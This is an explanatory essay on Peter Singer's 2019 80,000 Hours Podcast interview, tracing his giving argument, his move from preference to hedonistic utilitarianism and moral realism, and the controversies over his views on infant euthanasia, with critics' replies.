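# Peter Singer's 2019 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast and how his views changed

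## The interview and the ideas it assumes

The 80,000 Hours Podcast, a series of long interviews about the world's most pressing problems, released its sixty-sixth episode, with Peter Singer, on 5 December 2019. Singer, an Australian moral philosopher born in Melbourne in 1946, was then professor of bioethics at Princeton University and has since retired. He became known for arguing that people in rich countries do wrong when they keep money they could easily give to the very poor, and that the suffering humans inflict on farm animals has no moral defence. Robert Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, interviewed him with Arden Koehler, who had joined the organisation a few months earlier and was finishing a philosophy doctorate at New York University.

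The occasion for the interview was a revised tenth-anniversary edition of *The Life You Can Save*, Singer's popular case for giving to the world's poor, first published in 2009. Charlie Bresler, who ran the charity that grew out of the book, recovered the English-language rights from the publishers so that the new edition could go online as a free ebook and audiobook.

*Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2019) includes a timed transcript of Singer's part, which lasts a little over an hour. After five minutes on his current work and the book, the hosts spend about nineteen minutes on his record as an advocate, twelve on effective altruism and eighteen on moral philosophy. The rest covers immigration and eating wild animals. Singer broadly agrees that eating wild animals is more humane than eating farmed ones. He says a hunter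 who kills a deer with a single bullet does negligible harm compared with a shopper who buys factory-farmed pork, though fish caught in nets die slowly.

Wiblin and Koehler then talk without him for almost another hour. According to the episode page, they discuss whether effective altruism should remain one big movement, Singer's thoughts on immigration, and consequentialism with side constraints, the view that we have a duty to do the most good we can without violating certain prohibitions.

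The interview covered half a century of moral philosophy in eighteen minutes. Singer summarized his views for hosts who knew his work well, and much of what he said makes sense only to someone who knows the writings it draws on.

### The drowning child

The oldest of these is Singer's (1972) essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. He wrote it in November 1971, which explains why Wiblin dates it to that year. It discusses East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had so far given about £65 million. Britain's share of the cost of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, already exceeded £275 million.

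Singer then imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in. His clothes will get muddy, but that hardly matters beside the death of a child. Few readers disagree, and Singer's point is that the principle behind their agreement reaches a long way past the pond. The tidiest version of the argument is in the anniversary edition of Singer's *The Life You Can Save*. Slightly reworded, it runs:

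1. It is bad when people suffer and die because they lack food, shelter or medical care.
2. If you can prevent something bad without giving up anything nearly as important, you act wrongly if you fail to prevent it.
3. By donating to effective charities you can prevent such suffering and death, and you need not give up anything nearly as important.

Therefore you act wrongly if you do not donate to effective charities.

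The pond example applies step 2. Singer did not want the whole case to depend on it, because intuitions about particular cases vary between times and places and he does not think they are always reliable. A reader who rejects the conclusion has to find a fault in the steps.

Most critics look for a flaw in step 2. Singer gave two versions of this step in 1972. The stronger version requires people to prevent something bad unless doing so would sacrifice something of "comparable moral importance", so they would have to keep giving until another pound would hurt them as much as it would help a refugee. The moderate version lets them stop once giving more would mean sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer thought the stronger version was correct, but he included the moderate one because even that condemns buying new clothes to look well dressed while other people starve. The book's phrase,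 "nearly as important", is deliberately vague, and Singer trusts readers to be honest about what in their own lives compares with the life of a child.

Neither version makes an exception for distance, or for the number of other people who could help. Singer argued that how much he ought to give depends on what others actually do. If everyone in his position gave £5, the refugees would have enough, but not everyone will, so his obligation is not limited to £5. Similarly, he would still be obliged to wade into the pond if other bystanders were doing nothing.

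Many people find the result too demanding. Drowning children are rare but the needs of the poor are constant, so a fairer comparison might be an endless line of ponds, each with a drowning child. Utilitarianism.net's *Study Guide* to the essay grants that it may not seem so wrong to take an occasional break from such a line of rescues. It proposes applying the moderate principle to the whole pattern of sacrifices instead of to each one, which would leave people room for their own projects but still require far more than almost anyone gives. Singer was less accommodating in 1972, when he expected very few people to do everything they ought to do but did not take that as evidence that they ought to do less. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Ethics and Absolute Poverty* (2021), by Brandon Boesch, suggests the gentler option of giving away a tenth of one's income, and cites research estimating that this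 would lower an average American's happiness by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale.

Luczak (2025), in *Rethinking Singer*, instead attacks the argument's logic, claiming that the conclusion does not follow even if all the premises are true. The premises oblige people to prevent suffering, and donating is only one way to do that. Someone might volunteer, start a charity, or campaign for better economic or climate policy. This objection seems logically right. Luczak adds that the version in Singer's *Practical Ethics* largely escapes it, because there Singer concludes only that we ought to prevent some extreme poverty. But the objection does little to excuse a person with money to spare from donating. After a month of volunteering, there is still suffering that they could cheaply prevent by donating, and the stronger principle applies to that suffering too. Only someone whose time or effort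 already amounts to about as much sacrifice as the principle can require is clearly excused.

Singer does not mention utilitarianism, the moral theory he holds, in any of the steps. He explained in a later postscript to the essay that he wanted to persuade anyone who accepted the premises, whatever their moral theory. Singer later changed his mind about what makes a life go well and about whether moral judgments can be true, but the argument for giving does not depend on a particular answer to either question.

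### From the books to the movement

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer extended the same impartiality to other species. He argued that disregarding an animal's interests because of its species is speciesism, a prejudice similar to racism and sexism. When Wiblin asked him in 2019 what the biggest practical benefit of his career had been, Singer said it was probably this book, and said he hoped his work on poverty might one day match it.

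*Practical Ethics* (1979) covers more subjects, including animals, global poverty, abortion and euthanasia. Singer wrote it as a preference utilitarian. In it he also argued that parents should be allowed to choose euthanasia for severely disabled newborn infants, a view that led to protests in Germany ten years later. The introduction on the episode page is unreliable on this point. It describes the protests as being about abortion and says they led to a weekly column for Singer in the *New York Times*. In the transcript, he talks about infant euthanasia, and about an invitation to write for the newspaper's Sunday magazine after a separate controversy over his appointment at Princeton.

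*The Life You Can Save* took Singer's 1972 argument to a general audience and added evidence about which charities work. In a Project Syndicate column that December, Singer (2019) named Cari Tuna as one of the book's readers. She and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up a foundation to do as much good as possible with billions of dollars. The first edition put the number of children dying before the age of five at 9.7 million a year, and the revised edition put it at 5.4 million. He attributed much of the decline to economic growth, especially in China and South Asia, and a smaller but important part to well-tested aid.

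The interviewers' own organisation also grew out of Singer's work. In The Life You Can Save's *Getting inspired by cost-effective giving*, the philosopher William MacAskill recalls that almost all his colleagues accepted Singer's arguments but that he could find nobody living by them. Then in May 2009 he met Toby Ord, who had pledged to give away everything he earned above £20,000 a year. That November they founded Giving What We Can, which asks its members to give at least a tenth of their income. Students who liked the idea also wanted to know which careers to choose, and in 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives free career advice to people who want to do good. It is named after the number of hours in a working life, assuming 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years.

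Effective altruism is the wider movement around these groups. Its members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others, and they have concentrated on global poverty, factory farming and the long-term future. MacAskill told Edouard Mathieu, in *The best books on Effective Altruism*, that he thinks of Singer as the movement's "grandfather". He said Singer stressed the obligation to help, while the younger founders presented helping as an exciting way to live. MacAskill rarely uses the pond in public because he doubts that it is the most persuasive argument. Wiblin told Singer there was not much chance he would be working at 80,000 Hours without Singer's books and essays.

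By 2019, Wiblin's priorities had moved away from the causes that made Singer famous. He described himself as focused on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority because it may contain so many lives. In practice, he meant reducing existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as a disaster that left survivors but ruled out any recovery. Wiblin thought this work called for a fairly small movement of people with influence over policy, research or large donations, whereas Singer wanted a broad movement with global poverty as its most prominent cause.

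80,000 Hours has since moved further towards Wiblin's view. It shifted its strategy towards artificial intelligence in early 2025, and its 2026 strategy says it focuses on existential-scale dangers from advanced AI, including biological threats and extreme concentration of power (80,000 Hours, 2026). The organisation still calls itself cause-neutral and says it would change course if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem.

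### Two utilitarianisms and three proposed shifts

All of this rests on consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. Utilitarians are consequentialists who measure consequences by well-being and count everyone's well-being equally, but they disagree about what well-being is. Preference utilitarians think we should satisfy the preferences of all those affected as much as possible, while hedonistic, or classical, utilitarians think we should bring about the greatest surplus of pleasant over painful experience.

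Preference and hedonistic utilitarianism usually recommend the same act, since people mostly want what they enjoy, but their recommendations can differ. Suppose a dying scientist asks a colleague whether the project she spent her career on has failed, and insists that she would rather know even if the answer is bad. The project has failed, and the truth would make her last days miserable and help nobody else. A lie would let her die content, and no one would ever find out. A preference utilitarian has reason to tell her the truth because she wants it more than comfort, whereas a hedonistic utilitarian has reason to lie because she would suffer less.

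Halfway through the interview, Wiblin suggested that Singer had changed his mind on three matters over the previous ten or fifteen years. He thought Singer had moved from preference utilitarianism towards hedonistic utilitarianism, and perhaps from moral antirealism towards moral realism, the view that some moral judgments are true whatever anyone wants or believes. He thought Singer had perhaps also moved from a somewhat person-affecting view of population towards the total view. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for people who exist or will exist anyway, so the happiness people would have is no reason to create them. On the total view, a population is better if it contains more total well-being, so adding happy lives is good.

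Singer agreed that he had moved from preference utilitarianism to hedonistic utilitarianism and from moral antirealism to realism. He said the two changes were related, because abandoning the theory of moral language on which his preference utilitarianism rested left him free to reconsider what is good. He did not claim to be certain of hedonistic utilitarianism, but said it was the most defensible view he could see at present.

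Singer rejected the suggestion about population. In one of his first papers, for a 1970s collection called *Ethics and Population*, he had defended something like a person-affecting view. In the same volume, the philosopher Derek Parfit published a criticism of that view that Singer called "devastating". Singer felt he had no adequate reply and more or less dropped the position. This change came some four decades before the interview and did not convert him to the total view. Wiblin and colleagues record that he had been "just uncertain about this issue" ever since, with some sympathy for the total view because it is at least coherent and consistent.

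## From satisfying preferences to promoting happiness

### How Hare got from "ought" to preferences

Singer took his preference utilitarianism from the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare. Hare introduced his theory of moral language, universal prescriptivism, in *The Language of Morals* (1952) and developed it most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He held that moral judgments are prescriptions, similar to commands. "Shut the door" is neither true nor false, and on Hare's theory neither is "you ought to keep your promise". He was therefore a non-cognitivist, someone who thinks that moral judgments do not state facts. Other non-cognitivists, such as A. J. Ayer and C. L. Stevenson, thought that moral judgments merely express emotions, which leaves little to argue about once people agree on the facts. Hare wanted reason to play a larger role in moral argument, and he thought the meaning of the word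 "ought" made this possible.

Suppose a student wants to practise the drums at midnight while her flatmate wants to sleep. Hare's reasoning runs like this:

1. If she says that she ought to practise, she prescribes practising for anyone in exactly this kind of situation. That includes the imaginary case in which she is the flatmate.
2. To find out whether she can accept that, she has to imagine being the flatmate, with the flatmate's preferences instead of her own.
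3. She cannot fully grasp how much the flatmate wants quiet without coming to want, just as strongly, that there be quiet if she were ever in the flatmate's place.
4. She now has to weigh the two preferences as though both were hers, and the stronger one wins. With three flatmates, she would add up all three preferences for quiet.

She can therefore prescribe for everyone only what best satisfies the preferences of all the people affected, which is preference utilitarianism.

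Singer came to think that the argument fails at the start, because nobody has to use the word "ought". The student can say she is going to play the drums without claiming anything about what she or anyone else ought to do. She is being selfish, but she has not contradicted herself, and Hare has not shown that she is irrational. Singer told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried for years, in various articles, to find something irrational in acting on judgments one does not universalize, and eventually decided that it could not be done within Hare's model.

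Michael Huemer (2009) raised a different objection to the same position in *Singer's Unstable Metaethics*. He pointed out that Singer tells most people they are wrong about animals and distant strangers. If there are no moral facts, it is hard to see what they are wrong about. Singer was also drawn to David Hume's view that people have reason to do only what serves their own desires, and giving away most of their income does not serve most people's desires.

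A review of *Peter Singer Under Fire*, the collection that includes Huemer's essay, describes Singer's reply. On Hare's theory, a moral judgment can be mistaken without being false if the person who makes it would not stand by it after imagining being in everyone's position. This is a fair answer to Huemer's first complaint. Singer partly conceded the second. He agreed that reason does not require anyone to act morally, but said it is not irrational to make great sacrifices if you care about being able to justify your life impartially. His example was Helen, who gives away a lot of money but spends more on hiking trips than she could justify impartially. She can still take satisfaction in doing better than most people. Deltete (2010), also reviewing the collection, found this odd, since Singer's books on practical ethics call on readers to change their lives because they have good reason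 to. Singer had in effect conceded to Huemer the gap between reason and morality that later made him give up Hare's theory.

In the 2019 interview, Singer guessed that he had abandoned Hare's approach "maybe 15 years ago", but he was still defending it in print in 2009. In *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, Singer (2025) finds the "first inklings" of the change in the 2011 edition of *Practical Ethics*. He says that discussions with the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek persuaded him while they were writing *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014).

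### Moral truths that do not depend on desires

After giving up Hare's theory, Singer still needed separate arguments for hedonism. In Hare's argument, preferences matter because the student has to imagine having them, and she never has to ask whether it is good for people to get what they want. Once Singer thought that moral judgments could be true, he had to ask that question. Moral realism doesn't settle the answer, because a realist can hold that satisfying preferences is what is good.

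He credits his realism to Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* and, to a lesser extent, to Thomas Nagel. He explained the central idea in a 2023 interview with Joseph Walker, *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*. Someone who wants oranges has a reason to go to a shop that sells them, and a follower of Hume would say that all reasons depend on desires in this way. Singer, like Parfit, thinks there are also reasons that hold for everyone, and that we all have a reason to reduce suffering, including that of strangers and animals, whether or not we care about it. If he is right, the drummer has a reason to stop even if she never says "ought".

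She may ask why she should believe in such reasons. Singer takes his answer from Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian who wrote *The Methods of Ethics*. Sidgwick looked for moral axioms that are self-evident on reflection and found three, concerning prudence, justice and universal benevolence. Singer considers the last the most important, and states it as the principle that the good of any being matters as much as the similar good of any other. This holds whether the being is a stranger, belongs to another species or will live in a future century, although we may discount a distant benefit if we are unsure it will happen. The word "similar" allows for differences in capacity, so a being that can experience greater good may have more at stake.

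Singer compares these axioms to mathematical truths. On one respectable view, mathematical truths have real content and any rational being could discover them, and he thinks the same of Sidgwick's axioms. Wiblin asked whether Singer had become a realist because pleasure and pain are real features of the world, which might give ethics a foundation in natural facts. Singer said no, because he still accepts Hume's point that statements about what is the case can't alone establish what ought to be. This makes him a non-naturalist, meaning that he thinks there are moral truths but that they aren't the kind of facts science discovers.

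### Why happiness and not preferences

The axiom of benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't define what their good is. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) accept this in their reply to critics, *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*. If autonomous action by moral agents were the only valuable thing, the axiom would not require us to care about most animals at all.

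Singer gave Wiblin and Koehler two reasons for choosing pleasure. He doubts that it is good to satisfy preferences that are "somewhat crazy", and he thinks that value lies in states of consciousness, so that a universe without conscious beings would contain no value.

Suppose a man badly wants the number of stones on the bed of a remote lake to be even. The number is odd, and a diver could remove one effortlessly. The man will never find out, and the stone makes no difference to anyone else. A preference utilitarian who counts every preference has to say that the diver ought to remove the stone. A hedonist can say that it does not matter, because removing it would not improve anyone's experience. Preference utilitarians often respond by counting only the preferences people would have if they were well informed, but this man may know everything about the lake and still want an even number.

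Other cases suggest that satisfying a preference can matter even when it makes nobody happier. A woman who lives alone asks a friend to burn her diaries unread after her death. She dies believing that he will, and whether he does affects nobody's happiness. Many people think he would wrong her by keeping them, and a hedonist has to explain that reaction away. The lake example shows that satisfying some preferences seems worthless, but Singer's move to hedonism requires the much stronger claim that satisfying a preference never has value apart from the experiences it brings.

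He also needs an account of pleasure that does not depend on preferences. This is hard because the pleasures of a hot bath and a good joke do not seem to share any single sensation. Sidgwick defined pleasure as a feeling that intelligent beings at least implicitly regard as desirable when they have it. Singer and de Lazari-Radek also consider the neuroscientific idea of a "hedonic gloss" that the brain adds to sensations. If the gloss is one particular kind of feeling, they have to explain why only that feeling has value, even for someone who does not want it. If it is defined by our wanting it for its own sake, pleasure again depends on desire. They left the problem open. The philosopher Adam Shriver's argument that pleasure and pain work very differently in the brain also made them less sure that the two lie on a single scale, as they must if hedonists are to subtract one from the other.

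Despite these doubts, they applied hedonism even to very small matters. In *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, the philosopher Brad Hooker objected to their equating what is ethically required with what we have decisive reason to do. One of his counterexamples was a person who picks the flavour of sorbet she likes less, which he thought was surely not morally wrong. They replied that it is wrong, though "not very wrong", because she brings less pleasure into the world and nobody else gains. They added that we sensibly save moral criticism for when more is at stake.

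The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user any experiences she likes while cutting her off from the world. Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher who specialises in Sidgwick, gives a version of it in *Is pleasure all that matters?* (Oxford University Press). A celebrated composer has a long life, with a family and friends who love her. A neuroscientist records all her brain activity, kidnaps a baby and plays the recording back to it, so that its life feels exactly like hers. A hedonist must say that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, although the second person never wrote any music or had a friend.

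Crisp draws on Sidgwick for an answer. People who aim only at pleasure tend to get less of it, so it often makes sense to value other things too. A tennis player who tries to win enjoys the game more than one who keeps checking how much fun he is having. A hedonist can therefore expect us to care about real achievements and real friends, and to recoil from the machine, even if only experience matters in the end. This explains the reaction but doesn't show that it is mistaken, because someone who thinks the composer has the better life can accept Sidgwick's point.

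### The argument from evolution

To dismiss reactions of this kind, Singer needs a reason to trust certain moral convictions more than others. He and de Lazari-Radek looked for one in evolution, although at first they were trying to solve a different problem. Sidgwick could not rule out egoism, the view that each person should do whatever is best for himself. Reason seemed to support both egoism and universal benevolence, which often conflict, and this left him in despair. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argued that evolution gives a reason to choose between them, and they developed the argument in *The Point of View of the Universe*.

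De Lazari-Radek and Singer began from a challenge to moral realism by the philosopher Sharon Street. She argued that natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors leave descendants, whether or not those values were true, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if our moral beliefs matched an independent moral truth. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accepted this reasoning only for some beliefs. When Walker asked about it, Singer used an example from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which an adult brother and sister have sex once, in secret, with no chance of pregnancy and no harm to either. Haidt's students said it was wrong but could not say why. Their reaction plausibly comes from an inherited aversion to incest that once prevented unhealthy offspring. If so, it is poor evidence that these siblings did wrong.

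Singer thinks we can explain the conviction that our own interests deserve special weight in much the same way. But selection is unlikely to have given us the principle of universal benevolence directly, because people who sacrifice their own interests to help strangers tend to leave fewer descendants. Selection did give us the ability to reason, which was useful for many other things, and Singer suggests that we grasp the principle by reasoning. He told Walker that the argument is not conclusive but puts the burden of proof on those who defend the convictions that evolution can explain.

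Walker suggested that impartiality might have evolved as a cultural innovation that spread because it helps large societies cooperate. Singer replied that selection requires rivals that die out, and there has been only one humanity. He also doubted that impartial thinking has much influence in the world, and mentioned the wars in Ukraine and Sudan.

Crisp, Hooker and Parfit all responded to the book in 2016. Crisp pointed out that evolution would not produce egoists either, because it would favour people who look after their relatives, as in the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's joke that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Egoism would then be no easier to debunk than benevolence. Singer and de Lazari-Radek granted the point about relatives, but answered that looking after yourself usually helps you to leave descendants while helping strangers usually does not, though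 this is only a difference of degree.

Hooker argued that evolution cannot explain some parts of common-sense morality either, such as the belief that we should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small one to a young, fertile relative. They replied that this belief already follows from universal benevolence, which always requires choosing the larger benefit.

Parfit imagined a shipwreck in which you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live somewhat longer. He thought you would have sufficient reason to save yourself, even if morality favours the stranger. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answered that your reason seems stronger only from your own point of view, and that Parfit was relying on the intuitions they had set out to debunk. But they agreed that their argument was "persuasive but not decisive".

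Crisp has since moved part of the way towards their view. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, an article that reuses their title, Crisp (2025) says he is now more inclined to think egoism is the weaker principle. One of his reasons is that egoism depends on the idea of a self that lasts through time, which he finds increasingly doubtful. He has not fully adopted their view, because he also thinks that philosophers who disagree with equally able colleagues should suspend judgment.

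The most damaging objection comes from Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*. Universal benevolence gives no guidance until we know what is good or bad for someone, and the belief that pain is bad is about the easiest of our values to explain by evolution, since animals that enjoyed injury would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad. We could keep that belief because it seems obviously true, but then people who find it obvious that they should favour their own children could keep theirs too.

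Going by what he said in 2019, Singer would answer that we do not need an intuition here, because we experience pleasure directly as good and pain directly as bad. This answer has some force. Evolution can explain why a broken bone hurts and a meal is enjoyable, but a creature in agony hardly needs a further evolved belief to find the agony awful. Kahane anticipated the reply and distinguished between knowing what pain is like and knowing that it is bad in the realist's sense. The distinction matters because Singer claims that my pain gives everyone a reason to stop it, including people who do not care about me. I can feel how much I want it to stop, but I do not seem to feel a reason that applies to strangers.

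Even if the evolutionary argument succeeds, it gives Singer no reason to prefer hedonism to his old view, since both views are impartial. If anything, it slightly favours the old view, because Kahane ranks beliefs about pleasure and pain as the easiest to explain by evolution, with beliefs about the value of fulfilling desires a fairly close second.

Singer thinks that evolved and cultural biases often mislead people, for instance when they feel that animals do not count or that they owe nothing to a starving child they cannot see. But he does not reject every intuition about particular cases. He described to Koehler a speech in which Heinrich Himmler told SS men that any decent person would find their murders repulsive and that they were right to commit them anyway. Singer wished that Himmler had listened to that repulsion.

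### Killing and replacement

The change from preferences to happiness matters most for the ethics of killing. As a preference utilitarian, Singer could say that killing a person is especially bad because people usually want to go on living, and death makes that impossible. He thought most animals have no such preference, so on that view it would not be wrong to kill a mouse painlessly and replace it with another that is just as happy. Uzan and Sekyra (2025), in *Editorial*, define this idea, replaceability, as the claim that it can be permissible to end one life if a new one will contain at least as much pleasure or preference satisfaction.

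To avoid the conclusion that people are replaceable too, Singer relied on what he called the debit view of preferences. On this view, an unsatisfied preference is like a debt, and satisfying it only clears the debt. A new person whose preferences are all satisfied therefore adds nothing overall and cannot make up for the frustrated preferences of someone who was killed. Taken strictly, this implies that almost every new life is a loss, since hardly anyone gets everything they want. McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* that the debit view is untenable, though he thinks other arguments can show that persons are not replaceable.

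For a hedonist, the wish to go on living does not count in itself. A painless death takes away the pleasure the person would have had, and an equally happy new person could supply the same amount. In practice, killing people would still cause grief and fear, so a hedonist has strong reasons to support a firm rule against it. But those reasons mostly concern the survivors and would not apply to a secret killing that nobody mourned. Full replaceability also depends on the total view, which holds that creating a happy life adds value, and Singer is unsure about that view. Hedonism removes his old defence against replacing people, but it does not by itself imply that we may replace them.

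Singer admits that the 2011 edition of *Practical Ethics* combined the two theories awkwardly, and says McMahan shows well the difficulties this caused him. He has not offered a new solution. In 2023, though, he was willing to accept even the replacement of humanity. Walker asked him whether it would be bad if AI caused human extinction but left behind artificial beings with far better lives than ours, and Singer said that we should wish those beings luck.

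### How sure he is

Singer is much more confident of consequentialism than of hedonism. When Koehler asked him in 2019 which moral theory he would find most plausible if consequentialism turned out to be false, he said he found it hard to imagine that it was false. As an example, he considered the rule that one must never torture an innocent person. He said he would torture a terrorist's five-year-old daughter if that were the only way to make the terrorist reveal where he had hidden a nuclear bomb, because it would save millions of people. But even if someone convinced him that this was wrong, he would still think he ought to do the most good he could without breaking the rule. His daily life would hardly change, since he has never been in a position to do good by torturing anyone. Consequentialism with side constraints of this kind was the only alternative he found plausible.

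This makes the alternative sound closer to his own view than it is. If an act can be wrong despite having the best consequences, consequentialism is false. Singer also argued that any plausible theory must say it is better to do more good once you have met your other duties. Most of his opponents would agree, but many think doing more is admirable rather than required. That disagreement affects everyday life far more than the torture case does.

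Singer admitted "a much more significant degree of uncertainty" about hedonism. His later statements show no further change of theory. In 2023 he told Walker that he believes in objective moral truths and that Bernard Williams's counterexamples to utilitarianism do not trouble him. In one of them, a botanist can save nineteen villagers from a firing squad only by shooting a twentieth himself. In December 2025 Singer still called hedonistic utilitarianism the most defensible form of utilitarianism. He was in his late seventies and wanted to spend his remaining time on factory farming, climate change and extreme poverty, so he left younger philosophers to answer his critics.

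## Whether controversy helped Singer's causes

People who admire Singer's work on poverty or animals sometimes tell him he should never have written about euthanasia for disabled infants. They say that it makes some people think he is evil, and that the subject matters less than his other causes. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the controversy had probably helped those causes more than it hindered them, because it brought him readers he would not otherwise have had.

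The view comes from a chapter of *Practical Ethics*. Singer (2021) explains in *Are There Limits to Free Speech?* that he had learned of medical staff in Britain, the United States and Australia who suggested withdrawing life support from newborns with a very poor prognosis. The babies then almost always died, often slowly. He thought it would be more humane to let the parents choose active euthanasia. As a preference utilitarian, he found this easier to accept because he thought newborns have no wish to go on living. He told Wiblin that he could hardly have avoided the subject in a book that defended abortion, because he had to say when ending a life stops being permissible, and he did not think birth was an obvious cutoff.

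### The German protests

Singer says he was not trying to provoke anyone. The book met no serious protest for its first ten years, perhaps because disabled people had not yet organised as a minority facing discrimination. That is good evidence about his motives, but it is irrelevant to whether the protests helped his causes.

A German translation of *Practical Ethics* came out in 1984 and sold very few copies. In 1989 Singer accepted invitations to a symposium in Marburg on bioengineering, ethics and mental disability, and to a lecture in Dortmund on whether severely disabled newborns have a right to life. His hosts withdrew both invitations shortly before he arrived. History Today's *Return to the Planet of the Apes?* gives much the same account and adds that protesters disrupted a German university course based on the book so often that it had to stop. In *A German Attack on Applied Ethics*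 (1992), Singer described his opponents as a coalition of left-wing organisations, disability groups and conservative defenders of the sanctity of life. *Silencing the singer* (1991), an article in the Hastings Center Report, links the hostility to the trauma of National Socialism.

The philosopher Georg Meggle then invited Singer to Saarbrücken, where people who wanted to shout him down filled the room. Meggle asked one of them to come on stage and explain why Singer should not speak, and then said it was only fair to let Singer reply. Singer's reply covered almost everything he had planned to say in his lecture.

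The protests brought publicity. *Der Spiegel* and other publications covered the dispute, and Singer appeared on television. He wrote soon afterwards that several million people had read or heard about his views, instead of the few hundred who would have come to his lectures. He also wrote that the German edition sold more copies in the year after June 1989 than in the previous five years combined. The comparison is Singer's own, and the earlier sales were tiny, but such a public dispute plausibly increased sales.

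Singer has much less evidence that the new readers took up his other causes. He says he knows that many German students started reading *Practical Ethics*, which has chapters on animals and global poverty, but the students in the cancelled course would have read it anyway. The coverage had made him famous in Germany for one view, and many of the Saarbrücken protesters were surprised to learn that he had written *Animal Liberation*, that he was on the political left and that his Jewish parents had fled Austria after the Nazis arrived. At one German discussion, someone asked why he didn't use his talents to write about animals instead. He answered that he was best known for writing about animals, and could see that much of the audience did not believe him.

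The controversy also deprived him of chances to explain his other views. Over the next few years, threats and protests led organisers to cancel two conferences and withdraw several other invitations. In Zurich, a protester attacked him on stage and crushed his glasses underfoot. As late as 2015, the organisers of a German philosophy meeting disinvited him over his views on euthanasia, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Peter Singer disinvited from philosophy meeting in Germany for views on euthanasia* (2015).

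### Princeton and the magazine article

Singer's second example is stronger. When Princeton appointed him in 1999, anti-abortion and disability-rights activists objected, as Reason reported. Steve Forbes, a Princeton trustee who was running for the Republican presidential nomination, called on the university to rescind the appointment and promised not to donate while Singer was there. One graduate wrote to the alumni magazine that nothing epitomized "the decline of Western civilization" better than the appointment, according to The Christian Century, which also mentions death threats.

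An editor at the *New York Times Magazine* then invited Singer to write something because the editor thought more people should know his views. Singer chose to write about global poverty, and the magazine called the article "The Singer Solution to World Poverty". A few years later he wrote another for the magazine about how much billionaires and everyone else should give. The response persuaded him that the subject had a public audience, so he wrote *The Life You Can Save*.

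In the Princeton case, Singer can point to the editor's invitation, the article it led to and the book that followed. His 1972 essay had reached many philosophy students through anthologies but few other people, so the article widened his audience. He might have received the invitation without any protests, since he was a new Princeton professor who had written *Animal Liberation*, and he might have written a popular book on poverty anyway. Still, it is reasonable to think the row led him to write the book sooner. This row turned out better for him than the German one largely because he could choose his subject, whereas in Germany he had to spend most of his time defending the view that had angered people.

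### What Harriet McBryde Johnson objected to

Singer has so far considered the effects on his own readers and causes, but disability-rights critics think the view itself harms disabled people, regardless of how many books it sells. Harriet McBryde Johnson, a lawyer in Charleston, South Carolina, had a muscle-wasting disease from childhood and used a power wheelchair. She challenged Singer at a lecture in 2001 on behalf of Not Dead Yet, a disability-rights group whose blockade at Princeton had ended in fourteen arrests. He invited her to speak to his students the following year.

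In *Unspeakable Conversations*, Johnson (2003) argued that a disability does not predict how good someone's life will be, because people born with one grow up with it, people who acquire one adapt, and both find pleasures that other people do not see. She also rejected the idea of replacing a disabled baby with a healthier one. She and her non-disabled brother each had such a peculiar mixture of gifts and flaws that she saw no common scale for comparing them.

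In their correspondence, she asked why Singer would let parents kill disabled babies but not others, given that he thought no newborn had a right to life. Part of his answer was that both biological and adoptive parents prefer healthy babies. She pointed out that mixed-race babies could be just as hard to place for adoption, and asked whether a law that let parents kill them would endorse racial prejudice. Singer agreed that killing them for that reason would be horrible, but he thought the cases differed because a preference based on race is unreasonable, whereas disability makes a person worse off.

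She disputed that claim. When Singer asked her to picture a disabled child on a beach watching the others play, she replied that she had been that child and had enjoyed herself, apart from her annoyance at people who felt sorry for her. She added that the public and doctors tend to rate disabled people's quality of life lower than disabled people do. If so, a parent who decides on a doctor's advice in the first days after a birth is likely to be too pessimistic.

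In *Peter Singer*, an interview for the *New York Times*, Marchese (2024) put a similar criticism to Singer. Singer replied that he had formed his view after talking to doctors and to parents of such children, one of whom told him that her son had suffered for nine years. He found it strange that intellectually gifted people in wheelchairs claim special insight into the lives of children with severe mental as well as physical disabilities. This is a fair answer for those children, who cannot report on their own lives. It does not answer Johnson's objection, because by her account, when Singer argued with her in 2001, he assumed that her own parents might rightly have had her killed at birth.

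Johnson liked Singer and found him considerate. When her elbow slipped at dinner, she asked him to move it so that she could reach her food, and he did. Some of her friends in the movement were appalled, and worried that her civility had given him a new kind of legitimacy. If they were right, publicity for his view harms disabled people in a way that he did not mention in 2019.

### Whether dislike of one view spreads

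Wiblin worried that people repelled by what Singer says about infants might stop listening to him about anything else. They might even reason that utilitarianism must be false if it permits infanticide, and conclude that they need not give to the poor. Singer answered that many people judge his views one at a time. Wiblin himself rejected the view about infants but accepted much of the rest. But Singer admitted that he could not tell how many people react as Wiblin feared.

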